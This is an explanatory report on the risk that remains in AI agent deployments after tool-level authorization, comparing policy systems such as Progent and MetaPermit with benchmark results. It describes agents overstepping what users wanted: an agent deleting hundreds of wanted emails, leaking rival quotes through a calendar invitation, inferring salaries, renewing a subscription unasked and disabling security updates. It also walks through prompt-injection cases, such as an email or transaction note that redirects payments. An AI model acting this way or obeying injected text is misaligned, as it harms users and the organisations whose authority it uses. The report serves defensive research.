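# Residual risk in AI agent deployments after access controls: unmodelled actions, tool chaining and authorization drift

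## What tool-level authorization checks, and what can still go wrong

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, with little or no human involvement between steps. In May 2026, six national cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on such systems, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It lists the usual components as the language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and a planning workflow. The model's output takes effect through the tools, which let the agent edit records, send messages and move money.

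Organisations control agents largely through permissions. Before a tool call runs, software outside the model checks whether the agent may call that tool, and sometimes whether the details of the call fall within set limits. This check is called tool-level authorization. It stops a great deal when it works, but a call within the agent's permissions can still do harm. The harm that remains possible after the check is a form of residual risk.

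### From a request to an effect

An office assistant at a small company might have four tools. The calendar tool reads and writes a manager's appointments, the email tool reads her inbox and sends from her address, and the file tool reads the company's shared drive. The payment tool pays suppliers on an approved list, up to $2,000 per payment. The manager types: "Get me ready for Thursday's meeting with the printing firm, and pay their last invoice if it matches the quote."

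The program that runs the agent gives the model a description of each tool. The model breaks the request into steps and produces a structured call containing a tool's name and arguments (for a payment, the payee, the amount and a reference). The program executes the call and adds the result to the model's context, where it can shape the next call. A call's effect is what it changes or discloses in the world. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a narrative review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) say that both reading and writing need authorization, so opening the inbox needs it just as paying the invoice does. They treat the model's choice of a tool as a proposal that another component must accept or refuse.

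For the invoice payment, the checks might run as follows.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The call comes from the office assistant | Whether the manager asked for this payment |
| Scope | The assistant may use the payment tool | Which task the permission serves, and how often the assistant may use it |
| Arguments | The payee is on the approved list and the amount is under $2,000 | Whether the invoice matches the quote |
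| Resource, at the payment service | This credential may draw on this account | What the assistant read before it proposed the payment |

The identity check is authentication, which doesn't determine what the agent may do. Scope usually comes from OAuth, a common protocol that lets a user authorize one program to act on their account at another service without sharing a password. The program receives a token with scopes, which are short labels such as "files.read" or "email.send". Surapani and colleagues note that such labels omit the purpose of the task, the permitted recipients, the relevant documents, a limit on the number of uses, and the point at which the task is over. Newer OAuth extensions can carry details of a particular transaction, but someone still has to turn a sentence like the manager's into those details.

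Limits can also be lost when a system turns a policy into a credential. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The written policy correctly records both the content and the recipient, but the system then issues a credential that carries only a general permission to send mail. Because the mail service receives nothing else, it would correctly validate the credential and still accept a message to Bob.

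Zhou and Zhang's vocabulary helps separate these layers. Authority is all the resources a person or program may access and all the effects it may produce. A permission is one specific allowed operation. A grant delegates part of the user's authority to an agent under stated conditions, and an approval is an explicit confirmation that lets a sensitive operation go ahead or widens the grant. Task scope is what the agent has to do and what it may do for that purpose. The office assistant's permission to pay any listed supplier is much broader than the manager's grant, which covers one invoice on one condition.

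The number of tools available to agents is growing quickly. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard interface through which agents find and call tools built by different suppliers. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that take actions. According to Zhou and Zhang, MCP's authorization specification, which is built on OAuth, standardises authentication and coarse scopes but leaves finer limits to other mechanisms.

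Where an organisation puts the check matters as much as what the policy says. Surapani and colleagues compare six places, from a guard next to the model to the service that carries out the operation, and find a trade-off. A check near the model can use the task and the earlier steps, but a call that takes another route can bypass it. A check at the service is hard to bypass, but it often receives only the identity of the credential holder. The permission systems of the large cloud providers have the same gap. They can authenticate an agent and restrict which categories of tool it uses but, in the reviewers' assessment, they do not tie a call to the task that justifies it or take account of what the agent read earlier.

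### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

These checks are based on two older principles of computer security. Least privilege means a program should have only the permissions its work requires. Complete mediation means the system should check every access when it happens, without relying on an earlier approval.

Agents are useful because they are flexible, so a developer who does not know which tools a task will need has a reason to provide all of them. Zhou and Zhang add that the permissions a task "requires" depend on the plan the agent picks. An agent that has to write a report might process approved records locally, or it might fetch a broader dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it uses, even though the first does the job equally well and discloses less. Limiting permissions to those the chosen plan needs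 will not reveal that another plan would disclose less.

A more familiar failure of complete mediation occurs when a system checks permissions once at start-up and stores the answer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer-support agent that keeps relying on stored authorization decisions after an attacker has taken over a scheduling component. The agent can then invoke account functions that should require a fresh check each time. Checking each call would close that gap but leave open the older problem of whose authority the call uses.

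Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler let users name a file to receive optional debugging output. It also updated the system's billing file, so it had permission to write to that file, while ordinary users did not. In University of Texas lecture notes, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, a user names the billing file as the place for debugging output. The operating system checks whether the compiler may write to that file and finds that it may, so the compiler overwrites the billing records. The compiler had authority from both the user and the system, and it used the system's authority to carry out the user's request.

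The six agencies apply the idea to an agent that handles procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors. In their scenario, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories to reduce friction, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to modify contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed the actions.

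The agencies wrote this scenario to illustrate a pattern, so it is not evidence of how often such incidents happen. It begins with an ordinary intrusion, in which a tool is compromised. The scenario is useful because it shows that each later check on the procurement agent works as the organisation configured it.

An attacker can misuse an agent without compromising a tool. In prompt injection, someone places instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model acts on them as if they came from its user. Surapani and colleagues describe a case that closely resembles the office assistant. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but not the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service receives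 a valid credential and pays. It can authenticate the caller, but it cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email. Hardy's compiler followed fixed rules, whereas a language model may respond differently to the same email from one run to the next, which makes the failure harder to reproduce and to rule out by testing.

### Residual risk and the risk before controls

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary's first definition of *residual risk* is the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a NIST report (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), defines it slightly more broadly as what remains after "risk responses", which include buying insurance and abandoning the activity as well as technical controls. For an agent deployment, residual risk is the likelihood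 and severity of harm that remain after controls have taken effect.

Quinn and colleagues define inherent risk, the counterpart of residual risk, as the risk that exists before management does anything specific to change its severity. They measure both by multiplying the probability of an event by the total loss if it occurs.

Some invented figures show how the two differ for the office assistant. Suppose that with no limits the payment tool could empty an account holding $200,000, and that the chance of this in a given year is 2%. The inherent exposure is $4,000 a year. A cap of $2,000 per payment limits the size of each payment but not the number of payments. If a single confused run could send ten, the possible loss is $20,000 and, at the same probability, the remaining exposure is $400 a year. Someone who looked only at the rule for a single call would estimate it at $40, a tenth of the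 real figure.

Quinn and colleagues expect the owner of a risk to compare the remaining risk with the level the organisation has agreed to tolerate, then accept it, add controls or give up the activity. To make that comparison, the owner needs an account of the harm that is still possible, which OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls the "effective blast radius", and a list of permissions does not provide this.

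### What the system permits, what its authors foresaw, what the user wanted

In an ideal deployment, three sets of actions would be identical: those the system permits, those people had in mind when they wrote the policy, and those the user wanted for the task.

For the office assistant, the permitted, expected and wanted actions differ widely. The system permits it to pay any listed supplier, read any file on the shared drive and write anything in a calendar entry. The people who wrote the policy pictured it booking meetings and settling routine bills, and the manager wanted one briefing and one payment. Some actions that she wants will also fall outside the permissions. Blocking these causes friction more than harm, but friction gives people a reason to grant wider permissions, as the organisation in the procurement scenario did from the start.

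When an authorization check works, harm can still come from actions that the system permits but the user did not want.

An **unmodelled action** is a permitted action, or a use of a permitted tool, that the people who wrote the policy did not foresee. Suppose they restricted what the assistant may attach to outgoing email but left the calendar unrestricted because they thought it only held appointments. The assistant invites the printing firm to Thursday's meeting and, trying to be helpful, pastes the company's notes on rival quotes into the description. The calendar service then sends the notes to every guest, including the printing firm. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar case, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require reboots.

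Tool chaining means using several tools in sequence so that their joint effect differs from the effect of each call alone. The assistant is allowed to read the salary file on the shared drive and to email suppliers, so it can disclose salaries through two permitted steps. A chain can also reveal new information without sending anything. Surapani and colleagues point out that an assistant with access to calendar, location, email and contacts may infer relationships that no single source reveals. Agents working in parallel can create the same problem. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates the purchase to two others, each with a limit of one item. Both stay within their limits, and the user ends up with two items.

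**Authorization drift** is a growing gap between what someone approved and what the agent does or is able to do. For example, while working on the printing firm's invoice, the assistant might notice that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and pay to renew it. OpenAI uses this same example of an invoice agent. The permissions may cover both the vendor and the amount, but renewal commits the organisation to a contract that nobody asked the agent to make.

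These categories overlap. The policy writers may also have failed to foresee the subscription renewal, and the salary disclosure is a chain that they quite possibly didn't foresee either. The distinctions are still useful because each category corresponds to a different gap in the check. Unmodelled actions arise because policy writers cannot list every use of a tool in advance. Tool chaining causes trouble because most checks apply to one call at a time. Drift arises because the agent keeps working after the moment of approval.

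### Two senses of "authorization drift"

Writers use "drift" and similar terms for two different processes. One, in-task drift, happens during a single task, over minutes or hours, as the agent's steps move beyond the task scope while its permissions stay the same. The subscription renewal is an example.

The other kind of drift, standing drift, takes weeks or months. Permissions, tools, credentials, models or uses change after approval, until the deployment no longer matches what the organisation reviewed. Suppose the office assistant began with calendar access only, and someone later added the payment tool to save time at the end of each quarter. Surapani and colleagues call this "tool-set drift" and recommend a fresh approval whenever the set of tools changes. Standing drift can also occur when nobody at the company changes anything. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that begins forwarding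 data to an outside service while its name and accepted arguments stay the same, so the old permission now covers a disclosure that the tool did not make when someone approved it.

The literature does not divide the terms so neatly. Surapani and colleagues use "authority drift" for permissions that become broader, or harder to trace, as an agent hands work to other agents within a task. They use "authorization decay" for authority that goes stale as a workflow evolves, including when a call that was valid at a task's first step may no longer be valid at its fiftieth. This report separates in-task drift from standing drift because their remedies differ. In-task drift requires someone to watch or constrain what the agent does during the task, while standing drift requires someone to review what the agent is able to do, even when it does nothing unusual.

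### Failures of the control itself

A stolen credential, an escape from a sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain the agent) and a forged approval can all lead to the same losses, but they are a different problem because a control failed or someone got around it. The remedy is to repair that control. When the office assistant pastes confidential notes into a calendar invitation, the check on the calendar tool applies the policy correctly, so repairing it would not prevent the leak. An organisation that counts both kinds of incident together may spend its effort strengthening checks that already work.

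Prompt injection is a borderline case between a security failure and residual risk. Surapani and colleagues describe it as a way of bypassing authorization, since it lets a stranger act with the user's authority through injected text. But the permission check still runs. The injected text changes which call the model proposes, and the check approves that call because the agent has the permission. A harmful call of this kind counts as residual risk, unlike one made with a stolen credential. Likewise, in the procurement scenario, the compromised tool is a security failure, while the approved payments are residual risk.

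### Three views of the remaining risk

There are three main views of how to deal with the remaining risk. The first is that most of the harm gets through because permissions are too coarse, so organisations should write more precise ones that take account of the task, the data and the agent's earlier calls. The second is that no permission, however precise, can settle whether a user wanted an action, so something has to judge whether the agent's actions fit the purpose of the task. The third is that both policies and judgement will sometimes fail, so the priority is to limit what an agent can complete before a person or another independent control has to decide whether it may continue.

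Most organisations combine the three, and official advice encourages them to. In one document, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend minimal permissions, continuous monitoring of behaviour and human approval for high-stakes actions. The views differ on which of these an organisation should rely on most, and how much it can safely leave to the other two.

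## The case for more precise authorization

The office assistant can pay any listed supplier because one payment rule covers every task it might receive. Many access-control researchers trace much of the remaining risk to rules this broad. A rule written for the manager's request alone could name one supplier and one amount. The assistant would then lack permission to renew a subscription, and similar rules for its other tools would keep it from emailing the salary file.

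A task-specific policy can also block harms its writers didn't foresee, if it allows only the actions the task needs and refuses everything else. The writers have to foresee only those actions, usually a short list for a single task, whereas a policy that forbids known harms leaves every overlooked harm possible. The calendar invitation that leaked rival quotes would be refused because preparing for a meeting doesn't require inviting anyone, even if nobody had considered that a calendar entry could leak information.

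Models also do not reliably limit themselves to the access they need. According to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), models tested on the ToolPrivBench benchmark often pick a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, especially after a temporary failure. A check outside the model applies no matter which tool the model picks.

### From a list of tools to conditions on each call

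The simplest task-specific policy is a list of tools. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the request and lists the tools the task needs, and the program removes the rest. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) compared such a filter with its own system and found that the filter stopped fewer attacks and that the agent completed fewer tasks with it. A list cannot restrict how the agent uses a tool, so the program must either remove the email tool or let the agent email anyone. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that OAuth scopes have the same defect.

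Progent adds the missing details through policies made up of rules. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids the call. Progent applies forbidding rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule. For the manager's request, one rule might allow a payment only if the payee is the printing firm and the amount equals the quote. That rule alone would not stop a second identical payment, so the system would also need a check against the payment history.

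Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model drafts them from the user's words and revises them as the agent learns more. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The agent then finds that it must summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules for reading messages and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that one recipient. One message contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to obey, but the call fails because no rule allows it to send email.

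The revisions are the weak point because the text that prompts them may come from an attacker. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, to search for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If no such call exists, the new policy takes effect at once. Otherwise, the change needs approval, either by a person or through a setting chosen in advance. Between approvals, the set of calls open to the agent cannot grow, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

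Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, Slack, travel and banking tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material that tools return. GPT-4o was the agent and also wrote the policies. The attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and in 1.0% with Progent. On Agent Security Bench, which covers ten other scenarios, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers report that the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it on both benchmarks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on Agent Security Bench involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. The researchers doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

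In these runs the approver accepted every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore blocked nothing, and the improvement came from the policies the model wrote. The first policy alone, which the model drafted before the agent had read any untrusted text, cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a security-conscious person reviewed that policy and every later expansion, no attack succeeded. The extra work would be modest because only 6% of policy updates were expansions.

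Both benchmarks measure resistance to attackers, but the office assistant leaked the rival quotes without being attacked. The evidence is only indirect for mistakes of that kind. A rule that blocks a call will block it regardless of why the model proposed it, but these tests do not show how often a model would write a policy broad enough to allow its own later mistake.

### Which plan, and which permissions

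Progent's model works out permissions from the request and from what the agent finds along the way. MiniScope, a 2025 system by Zhu and colleagues, starts from the agent's proposed plan. Xu (2026) explains in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* that MiniScope ranks a broad OAuth scope above the narrower ones it includes. It then solves an integer program, an optimisation in which each scope is either in or out, to find the set that covers the plan with the lowest penalty under a chosen measure. The user approves the result.

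An exact answer to this problem can still be too generous if the plan is needlessly intrusive. Zhou and Zhang therefore put a condition on the choice of plan. Suppose that Π is the set of plans that would achieve the user's goal to an acceptable standard, that A(π) is the set of permissions a plan π requires, and that G is the set of permissions the current grant supplies. The agent should look for

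a plan π in Π such that A(π) ⊆ G.

Zhou and Zhang propose that an agent first look for an adequate way to do the job with the authority it already has. In their report-writing example, if the grant does not cover disclosure to an outside analysis service, only the plan that processes the records locally qualifies. If no plan qualifies, the agent should request a specific extension, offer a reduced result or ask the user what they want. Because an agent may need to explore before it can tell which plans are feasible, they also suggest authorizing a limited exploration first and the work itself afterwards.

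Several plans, or several sets of permissions for one plan, may be sufficient for a task, and there is not always a single smallest set. Xu generated tasks from the structure of the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services, then searched for the smallest sufficient set of permissions for each task. Between 30% and 33% of the Microsoft tasks had at least two candidates, each of which allowed something the other did not. The figure was 3.2% for tasks built from Google's own groupings of operations.

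For example, an agent that needs to read project details in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, can hold either a permission that covers 286 operations across 10 services and includes the power to change data, or a read-only permission that covers 565 operations across 27 services. Which one counts as smaller depends on whether the organisation worries more about alteration or disclosure. An optimiser will return one of them, and the person approving it may never learn that the other existed.

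Letting the agent choose between grants does not solve the problem either. Xu gave six leading models 1,708 such choices, and in 22.1% of them the model picked a grant that another option matched or beat on all four of Xu's measures of risk. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. The results show that "least privilege" sometimes requires deciding which risk matters more. The percentages do not measure how often a deployed agent would face this problem, because the tasks came from tables rather than from agents at work.

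### What may shape a policy

If a model writes the policy while the agent works, someone has to decide which material the model may rely on. Conseca, a 2025 system by Tsai and Bagdasarian, generates a policy for each task from context that its designers have marked as trusted, and keeps that context separate from everything else.

Zhou and Zhang add that trust in a source should depend on the decision at hand. If a grant already permits sending to a partner contact, a company directory can identify that contact as Alice. But a request in a retrieved document to copy in Bob would add a new recipient, which only someone with authority over the grant can approve. Limiting the form of a source's answer, for example to "yes" or "no", does not remove the problem. If the agent asks whether a draft is approved for release, a "yes" could still lead it to send confidential data out of the company.

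The published evidence on Conseca is limited. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) cites a completion rate of 60% on 20 Linux tasks. It also criticizes generated policies in general, because a model may write different policies for nearly identical requests. Policies that people write in advance avoid that variation, but they don't cover requests nobody anticipated.

MetaPermit tries to avoid both problems with one fixed policy for all tasks. For each proposed call, a language model fills in five fields that record whether the user wants an action at all, whether the goal is clear, whether the action is risky, whether the tool serves the goal, and whether the request justifies the arguments. An ordered list of rules then turns those values into a decision.

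In the researchers' example, a user asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500, but a note in her transaction history contains an instruction to send the money to Eve. The payment tool serves the user's goal, but her request does not justify paying Eve, so a rule blocks the call. The agent receives the reason and then pays Bob.

Ma and colleagues ran 7,545 attack cases on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDyn extends AgentDojo with longer, more open-ended tasks in which the agent should sometimes follow instructions from outside sources. With the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, attacks succeeded in 26.5% of cases without a defence and in none with MetaPermit. MetaPermit also reduced completion of the user's own tasks from 62.4% to 50.1%, and the loss was very uneven.

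| Task suite, under attack | Tasks completed without a defence | Tasks completed with MetaPermit |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 65.2% | 77.1% |
| Slack | 67.4% | 50.1% |
| Travel | 54.4% | 69.6% |
| Banking | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| Shopping | 45.1% | 9.3% |
| Daily life | 61.0% | 14.8% |
| GitHub | 69.1% | 19.2% |

On the four AgentDojo suites, task completion rises for office work and travel but falls by about six points for banking and 17 points for Slack. On the three open-ended suites, the agent loses most of its usefulness. Ma and colleagues point out that the undefended agent often completes the user's task but also carries out the attack. The overall share of cases in which the task succeeds and the attack fails is almost the same, at 50.9% without the policy and 50.1% with it.

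More precise authorization offers less benefit when the model already resists most attacks. Without a defence, attacks on MiniMax-M2.7 succeeded in only 2.9% of cases. MetaPermit reduced that to nearly zero, but task completion fell from 62.8% to 53.9%. An organisation using that model would give up roughly nine completed tasks in a hundred to prevent about three successful attacks. That could be worthwhile for payments but is hard to justify for meeting notes.

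MetaPermit's fixed policy also does not make the outcome fully predictable. When Ma and colleagues ran each of 50 queries 20 times through the unchanged system, it reached the same decision every time for 42% of them, compared with 32% for a model asked directly to allow or deny the call. The rules are deterministic, but two of the five fields record a model's assessment of whether the call fits the user's request, so MetaPermit already relies partly on the kind of judgement that the second view treats as central.

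### Tools that appear only when their preconditions hold

The checks described so far apply after the model has proposed a call. Another approach hides a dangerous tool from the model until there is a reason to use it. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, call their version risk-aware causal gating. Each tool has a description that lists the facts it needs, the facts it produces and its level of risk. A tool above low risk also has authorization facts, which must hold before it becomes available.

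At each step, the program looks for a route from the current state to the goal and shows the model only the tools for the next step on that route. Suppose a user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget. The email-sending tool stays hidden until the system records that the user, a verification tool or a system-controlled check has confirmed the recipient. If none of these can confirm the recipient, the tool stays hidden and the program asks for outside help.

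The program also has to weigh safety against length when it chooses a route. It scores a route as

cost of the steps + λ × total risk,

where low, medium and high risk count as 0, 1 and 4, and λ is a number the operator sets. A higher λ makes the program accept a longer route to avoid a dangerous tool. With each step costing 1, a safe route five steps longer than a route with one high-risk tool breaks even at λ = 5/4, or 1.25.

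Iyer and Babu tested the method on 182 simulated tasks with a library of 100 tools. They designed 80 of the tasks to make a dangerous tool look attractive before the agent had authorization to use it, and ran 240 attack trials on those. The agent was a simple program that obeyed any planted instruction whenever the tool was visible. It obeyed in every trial when it could see all the tools, in 75% when it could see only tools whose ordinary preconditions held, and in 25% when it could see only those needed for the next step. Adding the authorization requirement reduced the rate to zero.

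At λ = 2 this protection did not reduce task completion. At λ = 0.5 completion dropped to 89%, because the program chose routes through dangerous shortcuts and then withheld the tools, which blocked half of the tasks that needed authorization. Seven commercial and open-weight models gave the same result on the 80 harder tasks. Requiring authorization reduced the rate of injected calls from 25% to zero, and the models still completed every task that required authorization.

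The zero is less impressive than it looks, because an agent cannot call a tool it doesn't have. The 25% equals the share of the 80 tasks into which Iyer and Babu wrote a dangerous shortcut. They acknowledge both points, and that they have not run the method on an independent benchmark. The completion figures are more informative, since a gate can easily be safe by blocking everything.

The paper's most useful experiment deliberately broke the assumption that planted text cannot set the authorization facts, and injected calls rose back to 25%. The gate also does not check arguments. Once the email tool is available, the agent may still write to the wrong person, so a deployment would also need conditions on arguments like Progent's.

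### Keeping the policy intact

A policy can be exactly right and still lose its force on the way to the tool. Zhou and Zhang address this with a second condition: every effect that the running system allows must be one that the approved policy allows. They write it as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

P is the approved policy. M(P) is the set of credentials and enforcement rules that implement it, and E(M(P)) is the set of all effects those controls allow. The mapping α redescribes each effect in the policy's terms, such as action, content and recipient. ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy allows.

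In the earlier email case, ⟦P⟧ has a single member, "send summary S to Alice". The credential grants a general right to send mail, so E(M(P)) includes sending any text to any address. The results of α include "send S to Bob", which is not in ⟦P⟧, so the condition fails.

The system fails this condition as soon as it issues the credential, even if the agent only ever writes to Alice. Watching the agent at work or counting successful attacks in a test might not reveal the problem. To fix it, the mail service could receive the limits on recipient and content and check them itself, or another component could enforce them before the request reaches the service. A system that also blocks some permitted messages would still meet the condition, but it would be less useful.

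Software can verify the condition in some cases. Zhou and Zhang require the policy and effect descriptions to use a restricted logical language in which software can always answer such questions, for instance one with a finite list of possible recipients. If it is unclear which resource a call will touch, α has to include every possibility. Limits on totals or on the order of calls are harder to verify because the sets then have to contain whole histories of actions.

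More precise authorization depends on knowing what each tool does. Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts, which list the resources a tool may access, the data it may send and to whom, and what it may change in other systems. An enforcement component would compare these effects with the policy before a call runs. The Model Context Protocol already lets suppliers attach hints about a tool's effects, but *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* reports no evaluation of whether agents use them.

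If a tool's contract lists an effect that the tool cannot produce, the check may block legitimate work, and someone will probably complain. An omitted effect is harder to notice, because the check may approve a call that the policy forbids without giving anyone an obvious reason to look again.

Suppose the contract for the assistant's calendar tool lists writing an entry to the manager's calendar but not sending the description to every guest, which the service also does. A policy that allows calendar entries but forbids disclosing rival quotes would then let the invitation through. The set on the left of the formula would be missing the disclosure, so the comparison would succeed even though the real effects fall outside the policy.

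Whoever writes the contract still has to foresee what the tool can do, so the problem of unmodelled actions has moved from the policy to the contract. This is still an improvement, because one good description of a calendar tool can serve every task and organisation that uses it. To find missing effects, Zhou and Zhang suggest combining analysis of the tool's code, records of what it did in practice and the developer's account. For an outside service whose code nobody can inspect, they suggest testing it in a sandbox, tracking outgoing data and marking any uncertain effects as such. The contract also needs revision when the tool changes.

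### Assumptions behind the view

Precise authorization can remove most of the remaining risk only if the policy starts from a correct statement of what the user wants. Shi and colleagues assume an honest user but accept that an ambiguous request or a careless approval can produce a policy broader than the task requires. Ordinary requests are often ambiguous. The manager told the assistant to pay the invoice if it matches the quote, and whoever turns this into a rule has to decide whether an invoice with an added delivery charge still matches.

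Tool descriptions must be accurate too, including the labels that mark a tool as dangerous and the list of sources that may confirm a recipient. Iyer and Babu had two people label their tools separately and used the higher-risk label when the two disagreed. This is a sensible precaution against honest mistakes, but it would not reveal an effect that neither person knew about.

The agent must also be unable to cause an effect without passing the check. Progent can be installed between the agent and its outside tools without changing the agent's code, but it then cannot control tools built into the agent. The other installation method covers those too and requires a few lines of new code. The problem is more serious when an agent can run its own programs, because a rule on the email tool does not stop a script from connecting directly to a mail server.

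Even if all three assumptions hold, a policy cannot stop an agent from choosing badly among the actions that the task requires. Shi and colleagues removed two AgentDojo attacks from their tests because the attacker's text only steered the agent towards a different legitimate hotel. They considered the attacks unrealistic, since someone who controls the hotel listings could falsify them, and even a person could not tell the difference. They also say that Progent cannot stop such attacks, because booking the wrong hotel takes the same permission as booking the right one. A narrower rule would have to name the hotel, but the user wanted the agent to choose it.

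## The case that permission cannot settle whether an action was wanted

Most requests leave part of the decision to the agent, though usually less deliberately than the hotel booking did. The manager who wanted help with Thursday's meeting didn't say which documents mattered, whether the assistant could contact the printing firm, or what to do if the invoice was wrong. The assistant has to decide these details itself, and it can decide badly without exceeding its permissions. According to the second view, part of the remaining risk therefore lies in the agent's judgement, and more precise rules cannot remove it.

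The clearest statement of this view comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It was responding to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, which asked companies and researchers in January 2026 how to secure AI agents. In its March reply, Anthropic (2026) said that NIST's guidance covers outside attackers and deliberate misuse, but not an agent that works properly, stays within its permissions and still does harm. Anthropic argues that agents are useful because they can reach a goal in ways the user did not spell out, and that the same ability produces the harm. Whether a route was resourceful or unwanted often depends on context that the agent cannot see.

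Anthropic sells models and agents, and its response also opposes prescriptive technical mandates, so it has an interest in concluding that rules cannot solve the problem. The argument therefore has to rest on its examples.

### Four actions that pass the check

Anthropic gives three examples, all hypothetical. The subscription renewal from OpenAI's guide makes a fourth.

| What the agent does | The check that passes | The unmodelled effect |
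|---|---|---|
| Asked to "delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person", it deletes every message that meets either condition, when the user meant only those that meet both | The agent may delete mail from this mailbox | The user loses messages she wanted to keep |
| Without access to email, it writes a message in the description of a one-on-one calendar invitation | The agent may edit calendar entries | The message reaches another person |
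| Barred from the human resources system, it works out salaries from budgets, public information and offer letters in shared storage | The agent may read each document | The agent knows the salaries and can disclose them |
| While processing invoices, it tries to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse | The vendor and the amount are within the payment limits | The organisation takes on a new contract |

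The deletion request is the hardest of the four to write a rule for. The user meant the messages that person sent last month, but the agent deleted everything from last month and everything from that person. Suppose 600 messages arrived last month, the person has sent 400 over the years, and 30 messages belong to both groups. The agent then deletes 600 + 400 − 30 = 970 messages instead of 30.

A task-specific policy would probably not help, because a model would draft it from the same sentence. Taken literally, that sentence describes the union, so the policy would allow all 970 deletions. Capping the number of deletions or moving deleted mail to a recoverable folder would reduce the damage, but neither would show which messages the user meant.

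If the calendar tool's effect contract listed sending text to guests, a policy against contacting people would block the calendar message. But the organisation may not have such a policy. It may have withheld email because it doesn't want the agent to contact anyone, or because nobody thought the agent would need it. In the second case, the user may have wanted the agent to pass on a note through the calendar. The agent's permissions would be the same in both cases.

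In the salary example, the harmful step is an inference the model makes without calling a tool. Suppose a budget sets aside $400,000 for the salaries of a team of three, and two offer letters give salaries of $130,000 and $120,000. The model can work out that the third person earns $150,000. An authorization check can run when the agent opens the documents or sends its answer, but not during the inference. Blocking access to the offer letters would prevent this inference, and they arguably should not be in shared storage anyway. But an agent that helps the finance department plan next year's pay may need both the budget and the letters, and the same rule would stop its work.

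OpenAI compares its invoice agent with an employee and conventional software. The employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and refer it to someone. The software would stop because renewals fall outside its rules. The agent may instead infer that the renewal serves its task, because invoice processing depends on the renewal.

A rule could also catch this, such as one that allows payment only against an existing purchase order. The rule would work less well if the order covered the original subscription and the supplier sent the renewal as an ordinary invoice. The system would then have to tell whether the invoice was a bill for something the organisation had already agreed to or an offer to continue. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring independent approval for new commitments, so that routine invoices can still go through. It agrees with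 Anthropic that a payment limit is not enough, but relies more on an enforced boundary than on the agent's sense of what is appropriate.

### Whether official definitions cover these cases

Anthropic also argues that the standard US definition of a cybersecurity incident misses such cases. Security teams use this definition to decide what to look for, investigate and report. It comes from a 2014 law on federal information security, and NIST repeats it in its current guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025).

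The part that Anthropic quotes covers an occurrence that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority". Anthropic thinks its examples meet neither condition. A user who grants calendar access has arguably given the agent lawful authority to use the calendar. The salary inference breaches no confidentiality in the technical sense, because the agent was allowed to read every document.

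The full definition in the U.S. Code (2020) has a second part, which Anthropic leaves out. It covers any occurrence that violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies. An event needs to meet only one of the two parts.

Including the second part of the definition changes the answer for some of the examples. If an organisation's acceptable use policy forbids agents to contact people outside approved channels, the calendar message is an incident. A policy on pay confidentiality might cover the salary inference. The email deletion probably violates no policy, and the renewal may violate only a purchasing rule, which is not obviously a security policy. An organisation that did not foresee the calendar message when setting permissions may not have forbidden it in its policy either, so the second part of the definition helps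 least with the actions that are hardest to foresee.

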